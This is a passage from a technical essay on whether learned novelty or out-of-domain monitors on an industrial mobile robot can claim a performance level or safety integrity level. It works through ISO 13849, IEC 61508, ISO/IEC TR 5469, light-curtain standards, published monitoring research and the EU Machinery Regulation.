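This is one dangerous failure in about 190 years of continuous running, comfortably inside the PL d band. The structure must also allow PL d. If the camera, computer and stop circuit formed a plain Category 1 channel, the result would be PL c at best, however reliable the parts. A product standard can be stricter. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), from the automation company KEBA, describes a draft under which a SIL 2 function had to tolerate one hardware fault or achieve a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. The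 example would miss that limit and need a second channel. These are ordinary engineering problems that a manufacturer can solve with better or additional parts.

The calculation so far assumes that working hardware always detects the danger. With one demand every 100 hours and 5% of demands missed, the frequency of misses is

0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

or one in 2,000 hours, which is about half a year of two-shift operation. It is five times the upper limit of PL a, the lowest level, and 500 times the upper limit of PL d. The hardware contributes only about 0.1% of the total, so better hardware would make almost no difference to safety.

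Adding misses to hardware failures in this way is an illustration, not a step in ISO 13849. It uses a relation that Lundteigen gives for safety functions on standby, in which the frequency of hazardous events equals the demand rate times the probability that the function fails on demand. The comparison with the PFH bands is fair because demands are frequent. After the monitor's hardware fails, the next demand comes within about 100 hours, so almost every undetected hardware failure leads to an unanswered demand.

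Many misses would injure nobody, because the aisle may be empty or the person may step aside, but a manufacturer can't discount the misses for this reason. Exposure and avoidance were already inputs to the risk graph that produced PL d, so using them again would count them twice.

IEC 61508 accepts a failure probability of 1% to 10% per demand for SIL 1, but only for functions with less than one demand a year on average. The detector's 5% is within that range, but the range does not apply because the robot would have about 88 demands in a year of continuous running. If demands came once a year, the misses would fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is inside the SIL 1 band.

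To keep the combined figure below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶, misses may contribute at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At the assumed demand rate, the detector could miss no more than one demand in 25,000. The manufacturer could also make demands rarer, for instance by fitting drip trays and shading the loading door. With a 5% miss rate, demands could occur no more than once in 125,000 hours, or about 14 years. Combining the two approaches is more realistic, but would still fall far short of meeting the limit.

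The average also doesn't show which situations are dangerous. Suppose one demand in twenty involves oil, and the detector always misses oil but catches everything else. Its miss rate is 5%, yet it gives no protection on an oily floor. If the oil stays there all morning, the robot misses it on every trip. Failures would not cluster like this in ten relays with the same average failure rate, which would not all fail in the same aisle on the same day.

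A performance level or safety integrity level applies to a safety function, in this case stopping the robot when specified conditions endanger someone. A monitor that fails to do so 5% of the time does not perform that function dependably. ISO 13849-1 calculates the PFH without counting such misses, so a manufacturer could argue that a level covers only hardware and development methods, and advertise a "PL d monitor" with the miss rate stated separately in its data sheet. This would mislead a buyer who took "PL d" to describe how dependably the robot stops. The manufacturer can accurately say that the monitor's hardware meets the PFH limit for PL d.

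### Four conditions for claiming a level

Any claim to a PL or SIL requires a specified safety function, a low enough frequency of dangerous hardware failure, adequate systematic capability, and validation. Systematic capability is IEC 61508's measure of how rigorously engineers worked to prevent mistakes when developing a part. ISO 13849-1 addresses the same issues through its requirements for specification, systematic failures, software and validation.

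The hardware condition is the only one of the four that is straightforward for a learned monitor. A camera or relay fails at the same rate whether its computer runs a neural network or a few handwritten rules, so the usual methods apply. Meeting the condition can still be expensive. According to Lundteigen's summary of IEC 61508, at least 60% of the failures of a complex device used without a backup must be safe or detected for it to qualify for any SIL, and at least 90% for SIL 2. An ordinary vision computer may lack the necessary diagnostics, but the manufacturer can buy or build one that has them.

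The specification is harder to write because "unusual" does not define what the monitor must detect. ISO describes a performance level as the ability to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions, so a manufacturer could try to claim a level for stopping when there is liquid or glare. No level can cover the monitor's response to conditions nobody has foreseen, but engineers want a novelty detector in large part for those conditions.

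Systematic capability is difficult to establish because the accepted software methods are designed for code that engineers write to an explicit specification, and much of a learned detector's behaviour comes from its training data. Engineers can review every line of the program that runs the network without learning which oil films the detector will miss.

Validation requires evidence that the finished function meets its specification. An engineer can open a saw's door, time how long the blade takes to stop, and be fairly confident that the next opening will give the same result. After the robot stops in front of one oil film, the engineer can be much less confident that it will stop for the next, which may be thinner or under different light. In the example, the evidence would have to support a miss rate of about one in 25,000 across all the specified conditions, which repeated trials with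 the same few spills could not do.

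## Specifying what the monitor must detect

Only a specified safety function can have a performance level, so the manufacturer of an out-of-domain monitor first has to specify when the monitor must act. This could be when the robot leaves its operational domain, when the camera image is unlike the training data, when the policy is about to make a mistake, or when somebody is in danger. These conditions differ, and a monitor that detected one perfectly could still miss the others.

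### Four sets of situations

Let w be a complete situation, including the floor, the light, the objects, the people and the robot's own speed. The camera turns it into an image x(w), from which the policy π computes a command π(x(w)). Each answer then defines a set of situations:

- O, outside the operational domain: w breaks at least one of the stated conditions, such as a dry floor.
- N, outside the training distribution: p(x(w)) < ε, where p is the probability density of the training images and ε is a cut-off that somebody has to choose.
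- E, policy errors: π(x(w)) is not among the commands that a competent operator would accept after seeing the same image.
- H, dangerous situations: a specified hazardous event, such as the robot driving into someone, will follow if the policy stays in control, and slowing or stopping now would prevent it.

The example robot can meet situations that belong to some of these sets and not to others.

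| Situation | O | N | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a film of water too thin to show in the image, with a person in the aisle ahead | yes | no | no | yes |
| a new poster on the wall | no | yes | no | no |
| a listed 5 kg casting that the policy grips by the wrong edge, above someone's foot | no | no | yes | yes |
| glare that hides a person, while the policy drives on | yes | yes | yes | yes |

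The wet floor looks the same as a dry one in the image, so a detector that receives only the image must give both floors the same score, and no threshold can separate them. The policy has not erred by the definition above, because an operator watching the same picture would also have driven on. The poster makes the image new, so the detector stops the robot unnecessarily. The casting appears in thousands of training images, so the detector raises no alarm while the policy grips it badly. If the object were an empty cardboard box, the same mistake would hurt nobody, and the situation would belong to E alone.

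A demand on the monitor lies in both O and H, but a novelty detector's score approximates N, the hardest set to define. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test pictures in steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. The data do not show at which step the pictures leave the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by whether it rejects the model's errors, a criterion that corresponds to E.

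They also tested how well N substitutes for E. In 54 combinations of dataset and network, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every picture from outside the training distribution and none from inside. Even when the outside pictures showed entirely new kinds of object, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and it did worse with distorted pictures. The missed errors were on pictures from inside the training distribution. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. The 7% depends on the mix of inside and outside pictures in the test, so the detector could miss a much larger share of the errors of a robot that spends nearly all its time in familiar scenes.

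In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a separate monitor for each of O, N and E and tested them on a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first monitor applied fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude. The second checked four statistical properties of the picture, such as brightness. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections. Only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures were inside the stated domain, so the team discarded the rest before training. The results below are shares of all 2,212 test pictures.

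| Monitors in use | Errors that got through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.2% | 0% |
| domain rules (O) | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| picture statistics (N) | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| internal values (E) | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| all three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Each monitor alone removed 4 to 5 percentage points, and the three together removed 9.7, so they mostly caught different errors. Together they still missed about half the errors and rejected 39% of the pictures that the network had read correctly. The experiment provides little evidence about H, because it counts a badly placed runway outline as dangerous whether or not the aircraft could still have landed safely.

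A specification that uses the term "out of model scope" has to define it, because published definitions differ. Guérin and colleagues apply it to any input the model gets wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that do not activate the internal features the network normally relies on.

### A test piece for novelty

Light curtains, which stop a machine when something interrupts one of their beams, have the kind of specification that a novelty detector lacks. Their standard, IEC 61496-2, expresses sensitivity as the diameter of a test piece, an opaque cylinder at least 150 mm long, that the curtain must detect. The curtain must respond to the test piece anywhere in the detection zone, at any angle when it is still and at any speed up to 1.6 metres per second when it moves. The stated diameter must hold under every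 combination of permitted conditions, including the worst permitted misalignment.

In the usual light curtain, with evenly spaced parallel beams, the test rod completely blocks at least one beam wherever it is. Any opaque object at least as thick does the same, so one rod can represent all kinds of hands and sleeves. The committee added test pieces for the exceptions it knew of. For example, some curtains send their light to a reflector and back, and reflective clothing could also send the light back, so these curtains must detect rods with reflective surfaces too.

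Laser scanners are harder to specify because they depend on light that the object itself scatters back. The 2025 edition of IEC 61496-3 nevertheless covers the minimum reflectivity of materials and the shapes of test pieces for three-dimensional devices (IEC, 2025). According to IEC's list of changes, it also contains requirements for a minimum probability of detection. A device that occasionally misses an object can therefore still be specified, provided that the specification states what the device has to detect. According to *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, a guide by the sensor manufacturer Leuze, IEC 61496-1 also ties each type of device to a fixed performance level (PL) and safety integrity level (SIL), for example Type 2 to PL c and SIL 1.

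There is no standard test object for novelty like the rod used to test a light curtain. Researchers usually test detectors with pictures from a different dataset or with artificially distorted ones. Detecting an obviously foreign picture, such as a frog on a warehouse shelf, doesn't show that a monitor can detect subtler novelty, just as detecting a tree trunk doesn't show that a light curtain can detect a finger. Distortions come in graded strengths, as rods come in graded diameters, but success with one kind does not carry over to another. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues distorted the landing pictures in five ways. Their statistical monitor rejected practically every picture with even mild noise. With one kind of blur, however, it rejected few of the pictures that the network got wrong, only 19% at the weakest setting and 16% at medium strength. The stronger blur was thus slightly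 harder to detect, whereas a thicker rod is never harder for a light curtain to detect.

### Requirements proposed by researchers

In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider the phrase "differ significantly from the training data" too ambiguous for safety work and instead derive requirements from the safety of the whole system. Two of their four requirements restrict the detector to accepting only situations that are within the operational domain and about which the network is certain. Under the other two, which concern the network, an output of "uncertain" counts as correct, and the error rate when the network is certain must stay below a set limit.

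Engineers can check the two conditions on K separately by searching recorded data for counterexamples. This requires data from outside the domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting it over a long period, such as a year, from cars whose sensors at first only assist a human driver. A robot manufacturer could similarly record images while people control the robot remotely.

These requirements are precise, but a detector that rejects everything satisfies both conditions on K. An image-based detector on the example robot could hardly satisfy the first condition any other way, because if it accepts the dry floor, it also accepts the thin film of water. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car may drive only in Munich but a standard detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities. They advise defining the domain by attributes that engineers can analyse,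 such as weather. That makes a requirement easier to check, but the wet floor is dangerous even when the water isn't visible.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, define what the monitor must detect by the model's measured performance instead of by novelty. They took 4,110 pictures of speed-limit signs and added haze and blur at five strengths each, which gave 25 versions of the dataset. An existing sign classifier scored at least 70% on 15 versions, between 40% and 70% on seven, and less than 40% on three. They then trained a second network to identify which of these three groups a single picture came from, so that the car could drive normally, slow down or stop. The second network was right for 92% of the test pictures.

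This method gives engineers a definite set of degradations to test against, those at which accuracy falls below a chosen figure. But the classifier may still misread a picture from the best group. The set also contains only haze and blur, and the test pictures had the same 25 combinations as the training pictures, so the 92% does not show how the monitor would respond to low sun or a sticker on a sign.

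Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, aim at H directly. They first simulated a cart that balances a pole, and changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many settings the motion became very unlike the training data while the controller still kept the pole up. Their monitor therefore predicts a vehicle's path over the next five time steps and computes

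ρ = (smallest predicted distance to any obstacle) − c

where c is the smallest permitted distance, 0.3 metres for a small car in a simulated corridor. A negative ρ means that the car will come too close. The monitor raises an alarm when ρ falls below a margin that adapts to its recent prediction errors. With five of the car's 21 laser readings missing, it predicted 94% of the violations, and 76% of its alarms were correct.

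A minimum distance is a much better basis for a safety function than novelty because it covers every cause of a collision, including unforeseen ones. However, it is difficult to sense reliably. Lin and colleagues assume error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles, which the example robot could lose in glare. Their statistical guarantee is a long-run average with a target of 90%, so failures can cluster in difficult places such as sharp corners. The monitor also keeps learning in operation, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows only for AI that cannot affect a safety function.

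### The specification argument

These difficulties support an argument that nobody can claim a level for a monitor of unfamiliar conditions:

1. A performance level or safety integrity level applies to a specified safety function.
2. The specification must let an assessor decide whether the function should have acted in a given situation without consulting the detector.
3. The monitor's job is to act whenever unfamiliar conditions could lead the robot to hurt someone, including conditions that nobody has foreseen.
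4. Nobody can write a specification of those conditions that satisfies premise 2.
5. Therefore nobody can claim a level for a monitor with that job.

The standards supply premise 1. Premise 2 rules out specifying the safety function by the detector's own score, as in "stop when the score exceeds 0.8". Such a specification is exact and easy to test, and suitable hardware could carry it out at PL d. But it never counts a hazard that scores too low as a detector failure. If an oil film scores 0.7, the specification does not require a stop, even if the robot then slides into someone.

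Premise 4 rests on the lack of any known property of unfamiliar conditions that is both easy to measure and tracks danger, not merely on the variety of those conditions. A light curtain does not need a list of every hand that might reach into a machine, because a tester can measure thickness with a ruler. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, count the lack of a well-defined specification among the basic problems of learned perception. Dario and colleagues add that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Those engineers are unlikely to be able to fully specify everything outside those conditions.

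The best objection to premise 4, drawn from the work of Lin and colleagues, is that a specification can define the harm and leave its causes open. This works where reliable sensors measure the distance to people, but the result is a collision monitor, which does not need to detect whether the scene is unusual.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers cannot justify an absolute rate at which a detector catches inputs from outside the intended scope. Measuring that rate would require a representative sample of such inputs, and engineers have one only for inputs inside the scope. They can still measure false alarms and compare detectors with each other. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to count them in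 a risk calculation.

The argument is sound, but premise 3 is a choice. The manufacturer can give the monitor a smaller job.

### A list of named conditions

The manufacturer can restrict a safety function to a list of conditions, since it does not have to cover every danger. The list might include liquid on the floor, light outside the range of 200 to 1,000 lux, and an unlisted object in the gripper. A tester can check whether each of these conditions is present without relying on the monitor. Dario and colleagues note that monitors which check explicit rules about the domain can be verified and certified.

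Kläs and colleagues give an example of how detecting one named condition can reduce the out-of-scope use counted in a failure estimate. A car's sign-recognition system is meant only for Germany, and they assume that 0.05% of its use falls outside its intended scope. Half of that is trips abroad, and a GPS check detects 99% of those, so the check removes 49.5% of out-of-scope use from the calculation. For the remaining out-of-scope use, including encounters with newly redesigned signs, they assume the worst case, in which the system always fails.

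In exchange, the manufacturer gives up protection against unlisted conditions, which was what made a novelty detector attractive. If a sheet of plastic blows across the aisle and the list does not include it, the robot has to be tolerably safe without the monitor. The casting that the policy grips badly would not appear on a list of unusual conditions. There is also less reason to use a novelty detector, because a model trained to recognise liquid, or a sensor that measures light, will probably do better at its one task. The detector can stay on the robot as an extra precaution.

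Even a short list of conditions produces many combinations, because conditions can occur together, as when glare falls on a wet floor. If each condition has five strengths, as in the experiment by Vardal and colleagues, two conditions give 25 combinations and six give 15,625.

### A requirement for the example robot

Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers derive a monitor's requirements from a hazard. For a mobile robot that must not hit people, they compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by a laser. The same approach works for the example robot. At 1.2 metres per second, the rated scanner's 1.0-metre field leaves the robot 0.64 metres for braking, and it needs 0.48 metres on dry concrete. A liquid that lengthens braking by more than a third therefore makes the field too short. At 0.6 metres per second the robot has 0.82 metres left for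 braking, nearly seven times the 0.12 metres it needs on a dry floor. An acceptable requirement could read:

> The robot shall slow to 0.6 metres per second or less before its wheels reach any patch of water, hydraulic oil or cutting fluid on its path that is at least 0.3 metres across and lengthens the robot's braking distance by a quarter or more. It shall stay at or below that speed until a worker has checked the floor and reset the function. This requirement applies in automatic mode, on the plant's concrete floors, in light between 200 and 1,000 lux. Its purpose is to prevent the robot from driving into a person whom the scanner has detected. The function requires PL d and may miss no more than one such patch in 1,250.

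To meet the requirement, the detector must also recognise the patch from at least 0.84 metres away. The robot needs 0.72 metres to slow from 1.2 to 0.6 metres per second, including the reaction time, and may travel another 0.12 metres before the next score.

The limit on misses comes from the earlier budget of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If liquid accounts for one demand in twenty, the robot meets a patch of it once in 2,000 hours, so the monitor may miss 4 × 10⁻⁷ × 2,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁴ of the patches, or one in 1,250. The limit for all demands together was one in 25,000. This looser limit for liquid does not make the robot safer, because glare and unlisted objects still need their own measures.

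A tester can check this requirement with the three liquids, a lamp, a sample of the floor and a brake test. The requirement covers films too thin to show up in the camera image, because the danger comes from the loss of grip. An image-based detector will fail on those films. The manufacturer could add the word "visible" to the requirement to help the detector pass, but would then need another measure against thin films, such as a longer scanner field or a lower top speed.

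## Learned software in the functional safety standards

A manufacturer that has written a requirement like the one for liquid on the floor must then build software that meets it. To claim a performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL), it must also show that its engineers worked carefully enough to avoid mistakes, which IEC 61508 calls systematic capability. The example robot's detector combines ordinary program code with a trained model. The accepted methods for avoiding mistakes work well for the code, but the current standards offer little for the model. The next edition of IEC 61508 relies on a separate document for the missing requirements.

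### What the software clauses assume

Engineers can calculate how often a relay will fail, but not how likely a program is to contain a dangerous mistake. According to IEC's 2025 draft of part 4 of IEC 61508, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. The draft still lets a manufacturer claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if the manufacturer has met all the standard's requirements, which are based on industry experience and judgement. For software, following the required methods therefore replaces measuring a failure rate. This is reasonable for handwritten code, because industry has decades of experience with programs developed this way, but it has no comparable experience with trained networks.

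The methods follow a fixed sequence, listed in the contents of IEC's 2025 draft of part 3, the software part. Engineers specify the software's safety requirements and plan its validation. They then design the architecture, choose tools and a programming language, complete the detailed design, write the code, and test the modules and then the whole. The 2010 edition has the same sequence, and clause 7 of ISO 13849-1:2023 has a similar one, with further guidance in Annex N. The ISO standard arranges the steps in a V, with specification and design down one side and tests up the other, so that each test checks the software against a document written earlier.

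Both standards assume that engineers specify what a program should do before they write it. Suppose an engineer writes the rule "if the floor sensor reads wet, slow to 0.6 metres per second". An assessor can trace that rule from the hazard analysis to the requirement, the line of code and the test. With a trained liquid detector, the assessor can trace the behaviour only as far as the training images. The detector's output for a particular patch of oil results from millions of multiplications, and no single line of code or parameter represents oil.

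Annex A of TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, goes through each method in IEC 61508-3. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition separates general code, such as arithmetic libraries, from the parts specific to one use, especially the trained model.

| Method in IEC 61508-3 | General code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| coding standards and restricted languages | applicable | very difficult |
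| static analysis (checking code without running it) | applicable | can be more difficult, and reveals less |
| tracing requirements through to tests | applicable | sometimes hard, because the requirement is hard to define |
| executing 100% of statements and branches in tests | applicable | possible for the code describing the model, but reveals less |
| formal proof | possible for portions of the code | hardly possible for the whole system |
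| probabilistic testing | applicable | applicable, with a target probability and a specified test set |

Engineers can correctly apply the table's method of executing every statement and still learn almost nothing about a neural network. In ordinary software, a statement that no test has reached may contain a mistake. A neural network's code, however, is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by parameters and adds the results, and it runs the same way for every image. Processing a single picture of a dry floor can execute practically every statement, so the tests could reach 100% statement coverage without including a picture of an oily floor.

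Annex A of TR 5469 lists many other methods as applicable to AI as well. This is convincing for configuration management, which tracks versions, but less so for equivalence classes. In that method, testers divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each group. But TR 5469 elsewhere describes deep networks as extremely sensitive to small changes in the input. Two oil films that look the same to a tester may get quite different scores, so a pass on one is weak evidence about the other.

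Training also complicates the rules on development tools, which exist because a faulty compiler can introduce a mistake into a correct program. IEC lists new requirements for such tools among the changes to part 3. A training framework would presumably count as a development tool, since it produces the parameters that run in the safety function. An engineer can compare a code generator's output with the design, but nobody knows in advance which parameters training should produce, so the main check on a training framework's output is to test the finished model.

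### The entry for artificial intelligence in Table A.2

Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3:2010 lists software architecture techniques, including "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. PL d corresponds to SIL 2, so this entry could be read as ruling out a learned monitor at the level the example robot needs.

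The row concerns AI that helps a system correct or work around its own faults. It does not rule out a learned liquid detector, which carries out the safety function itself. Even for the AI that the row covers, "not recommended" lets a developer use the technique after justifying it and agreeing the justification with the assessor. TR 5469 lists the row as under review. The manufacturer still gets little help from the table, because nothing else in it explains how to develop a trained model to SIL 2.

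The same table's row on fault detection is closer to the monitor's purpose. TR 5469 suggests detecting faults in AI by checking whether the distribution of inputs has shifted and whether new objects have appeared, which is what an out-of-domain monitor does. The entry gives a manufacturer a good reason to fit a monitor alongside a learned component, but does not specify how well it must work.

ISO/TR 22100-5 gives machinery designers no further help, because it excludes AI in safety-related sensors and control parts. It describes, for instance, a laser cutting machine that uses about 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to remove finished parts from a metal sheet. When the machine fails to remove a part and a later attempt succeeds, it shares the data, and other machines of its type learn from them. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so ISO sees no need for extra safety measures,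 even though the machines keep learning. On the example robot, a learned monitor, rather than conventional equipment, would protect people.

### Technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. No known methods achieve that reduction for class III. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition combines the classes with the usage levels, which describe the AI's place relative to the safety function.

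| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | apply existing standards | apply an appropriate set of requirements | no adequate set of methods known |
| D (no effect on the safety function) | apply existing standards | apply existing standards | apply existing standards |

According to a footnote, engineers establish the "appropriate set of requirements" by applying the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards together with considerations from the report's literature review. The table uses the same phrase for a detector that alone protects people and for one that only affects how often a scanner has to act, so the manufacturer has to decide how much stricter the requirements for the first detector should be. Class III reflects the state of knowledge when ISO and IEC published the report in 2024, and new methods could move a technology out of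 that class.

TR 5469 rules out learning during operation except at level D, because a model that keeps improving moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. For example, the robot's detector might update its model of a normal floor every night from that day's images. If a leak left oil in an aisle for a month, the detector could learn to treat an oily floor as normal.

Occasional recalibration by a technician is different, because the detector stays fixed between changes. The manufacturer can treat a new threshold or a retrained model as a software modification. Annex A calls for an analysis of the change's impact, new checks on the affected modules and, depending on the impact, validation of the whole system. It also advises manufacturers to plan for foreseeable changes during development, for instance by defining what has to happen when the model changes. These steps could be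 expensive for a novelty detector, which may need a new threshold in every factory.

### How a class II technology gets its requirements

For class II, TR 5469 uses a three-stage realization principle, which divides an AI system's creation and use into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs into outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, break them down into specific topics, find methods that address those topics, and set acceptance criteria. They then have to show, in an overall argument, that meeting the criteria makes the risk acceptable.

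The Bureau of Indian Standards edition includes a worked example of a driverless truck much like the example robot. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. Ordinary software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view and triggers a protective stop if anything is too close. The report assigns the network usage level A1 and class II, and leaves the rest of the chain to existing standards.

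The engineers in this example must address six properties, including whether they can specify what the network must do, whether the factory differs from the training environment, and whether they can verify the network's performance. To verify performance, they must define a correct output, choose the range of inputs to test, and decide in advance what counts as complete testing. They measure performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set. The example gives no figures, such as a permitted error or miss rate. It shows which kinds of evidence a manufacturer would need, but does not show that any actual network is good enough for PL d.

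The truck's network also has a much easier task to specify than a novelty detector. An engineer can measure the distance to a shelf with a laser and calculate how wrong each pixel is, but no such measurement exists for novelty. Annex A mentions that standards for protective sensors already break down the detection of people into measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Conventional code then checks whether anything is too close.

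A detector for liquid is more like the truck's network, because testers can pour oil onto a sample of floor, record where it lies, and compare the detector's output with that record. Labelling existing photographs would be harder. In the report's other worked example, a vision system for cars, two people independently mark lane boundaries pixel by pixel, and a third repeats the work on a random tenth of the images. This catches careless labelling, but all three people can miss a film of water that is too thin to see in a photograph.

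### The detector layer by layer

A detector can contain technology of more than one class, because TR 5469 lets engineers classify its parts separately. It gives C++ libraries as an example of class I and considers deep learning models more likely to be class II or III. Applied to the example robot, the scheme gives roughly this result:

| Part of the detector | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
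| arithmetic libraries and the program that runs the network | I | engineers can specify the result of every operation and test it |
| comparison of the score with the threshold | I | one line of ordinary code |
| statistical distance on a few measured quantities | I | engineers can check every parameter |
| deep network that recognises specified liquids | II | testers can establish the correct answer independently |
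| deep network whose features feed a general novelty score | III | nobody can define the correct answer for unforeseen conditions |

The third row depends on the model's size. TR 5469 allows class I for parameters that engineers set by hand, and for learned parameters that they analyse and verify afterwards. Suppose a detector uses only the average brightness and the contrast of each image. In the training images, brightness averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, contrast averages 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is 0.6. The Mahalanobis distance then uses five parameters: two averages (120 and 40), two variances (400 and 25) and one covariance (0.6 × 20 × 5 = 60).

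An engineer can work out by hand how this detector will respond. An image with a brightness of 60 and a contrast of 40 is three standard deviations darker than average. Its distance is

d = 3 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 3.75

which is more than 3 because dark images usually have low contrast too, so a dark image with normal contrast is more unusual. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector would raise an alarm. The engineer can confirm that the five numbers describe the factory's lighting and repeat the calculation for the darkest permitted aisle.

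The same formula applied to 512 features from a deep network needs 512 averages and 131,328 variances and covariances. The features have no agreed meaning, and the network that produces them may have millions of parameters. The formula is still simple enough to program and test as class I software, but doing so does not show what a distance of 3.75 means for a film of oil.

By contrast, engineers can develop the small detector by accepted methods, and it would work well for monitoring light outside the permitted range. But an oil film may hardly change an image's average brightness or contrast, and the detector will then miss it every time. Class I status shows only that existing standards can govern how a part is developed, so engineers still have to show that it detects the right thing.

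The last two rows of the table are a judgement, since TR 5469 does not classify novelty detectors. Both networks could have the same structure and run on the same computer, but they differ in whether engineers can specify the task. That determines whether engineers can identify methods to show that the network performs it. An assessor might put the novelty network in class II if the manufacturer limited its task to a list of named conditions.

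A network that depends on a class I library still stays in class II or III, because the stop relies on both. The manufacturer can sometimes avoid this problem by replacing the network with traditional software based on knowledge extracted from it, an approach TR 5469 mentions. If engineers found that the network recognised wet floors mainly by reflections of the ceiling lamps, they could write a rule that detects such reflections and validate that rule. The rule would be easier to certify, but it might miss more liquid than the network does and so protect people less well.

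### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts this classification under the name "software technology classes". According to IEC's 2025 draft of part 1, the standard applies to class I software and, together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The draft's scope statement does not include class III software, but a note allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. The example robot's computer could therefore meet the hardware requirements for SIL 2 while running a novelty network to which no SIL applies.

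The corresponding statement in IEC's draft of part 3 names all three classes without the condition about TS 22440. The statement's wording is incomplete, so it is weak evidence that the committee wanted to admit class III software.

The final draft still defines classes I, II and III, according to IEC's summary of part 4. IEC's summary of part 1 lists a clarification of the scope on artificial intelligence. Neither summary gives the condition for class II, so the final wording may differ from the 2025 draft. IEC still listed the edition as in development when voting closed in November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected availability date.

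IEC's summary of part 3 also mentions separate guidance on "data driven systems". The 2025 draft titles its guidance in this area "systems configured by application data", which normally means general programs that engineers adapt with settings, rather than machine learning. An example is a railway control system that receives a table of the local tracks and signals.

A neural network's parameters cannot be checked in the way a general program's settings can. An engineer can compare an entry in a track table with the actual track, but a single network parameter does not describe anything in the factory. According to TR 5469, a model without its parameters also contains little knowledge of its purpose. A manufacturer might argue that the network is a general program too and its parameters are just settings, but accepting this would exempt most of what determines the detector's behaviour from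 the rules for software.

The new edition's usefulness for learned monitors will depend largely on TS 22440, which a joint group from the ISO/IEC committees on AI and functional safety is developing. Part 3 will contain examples of AI inside safety functions, of conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and of AI as a development tool. According to ISO/IEC's schedule, the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer that wants to use class II software before both documents are available has to assemble its own requirements from TR 5469 and convince an assessor that they are sufficient.

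### The EU Machinery Regulation

A manufacturer selling robots in the European Union also has to follow Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machinery themselves, but for products listed in Part A of Annex I they have to involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state.

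That list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machinery with such a system built in, unless the system was already on the market as a separate product. For listed machinery of this kind, the notified body assesses only the built-in system. A monitor that people depend on to stop the robot could fall under either entry. There is a good case that a monitor used only as an extra precaution falls under neither, because it does not ensure a safety function.

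The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the entries cover a model that stops learning before delivery. In ordinary language, a frozen model does not evolve. The Regulation's general principles support this reading, because they require manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market. But the phrase "using machine learning approaches" could refer to how the behaviour arose during training. A frozen network is also as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, and this difficulty is a large part of the case for independent assessment.

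Under the narrow reading, the Regulation would require independent assessment for monitors that keep learning but not for the usual kind, which are trained offline. TR 5469 already advises against monitors that keep learning, since it allows only offline learning for AI in a safety function. The requirement would therefore cover only monitors that a manufacturer following the report would never build. This odd result is a good reason to prefer the broader reading, though it does not settle what the text means. Until the Commission or a court does, a cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body for any learned monitor that people depend on.

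For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the Regulation also requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct it at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year. For the example robot, this could mean storing the detector's scores and the images that led to each stop. Images from runs without a stop would be at least as valuable, since they would include any cases the detector missed.

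The 2026 Digital Omnibus makes these provisions more important, because the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. For now, a notified body may have to assess a learned monitor without a harmonised standard for doing so. Its approval would show that the product meets the Regulation's requirements, which is not the same as achieving a PL or SIL.

### What a certificate covers

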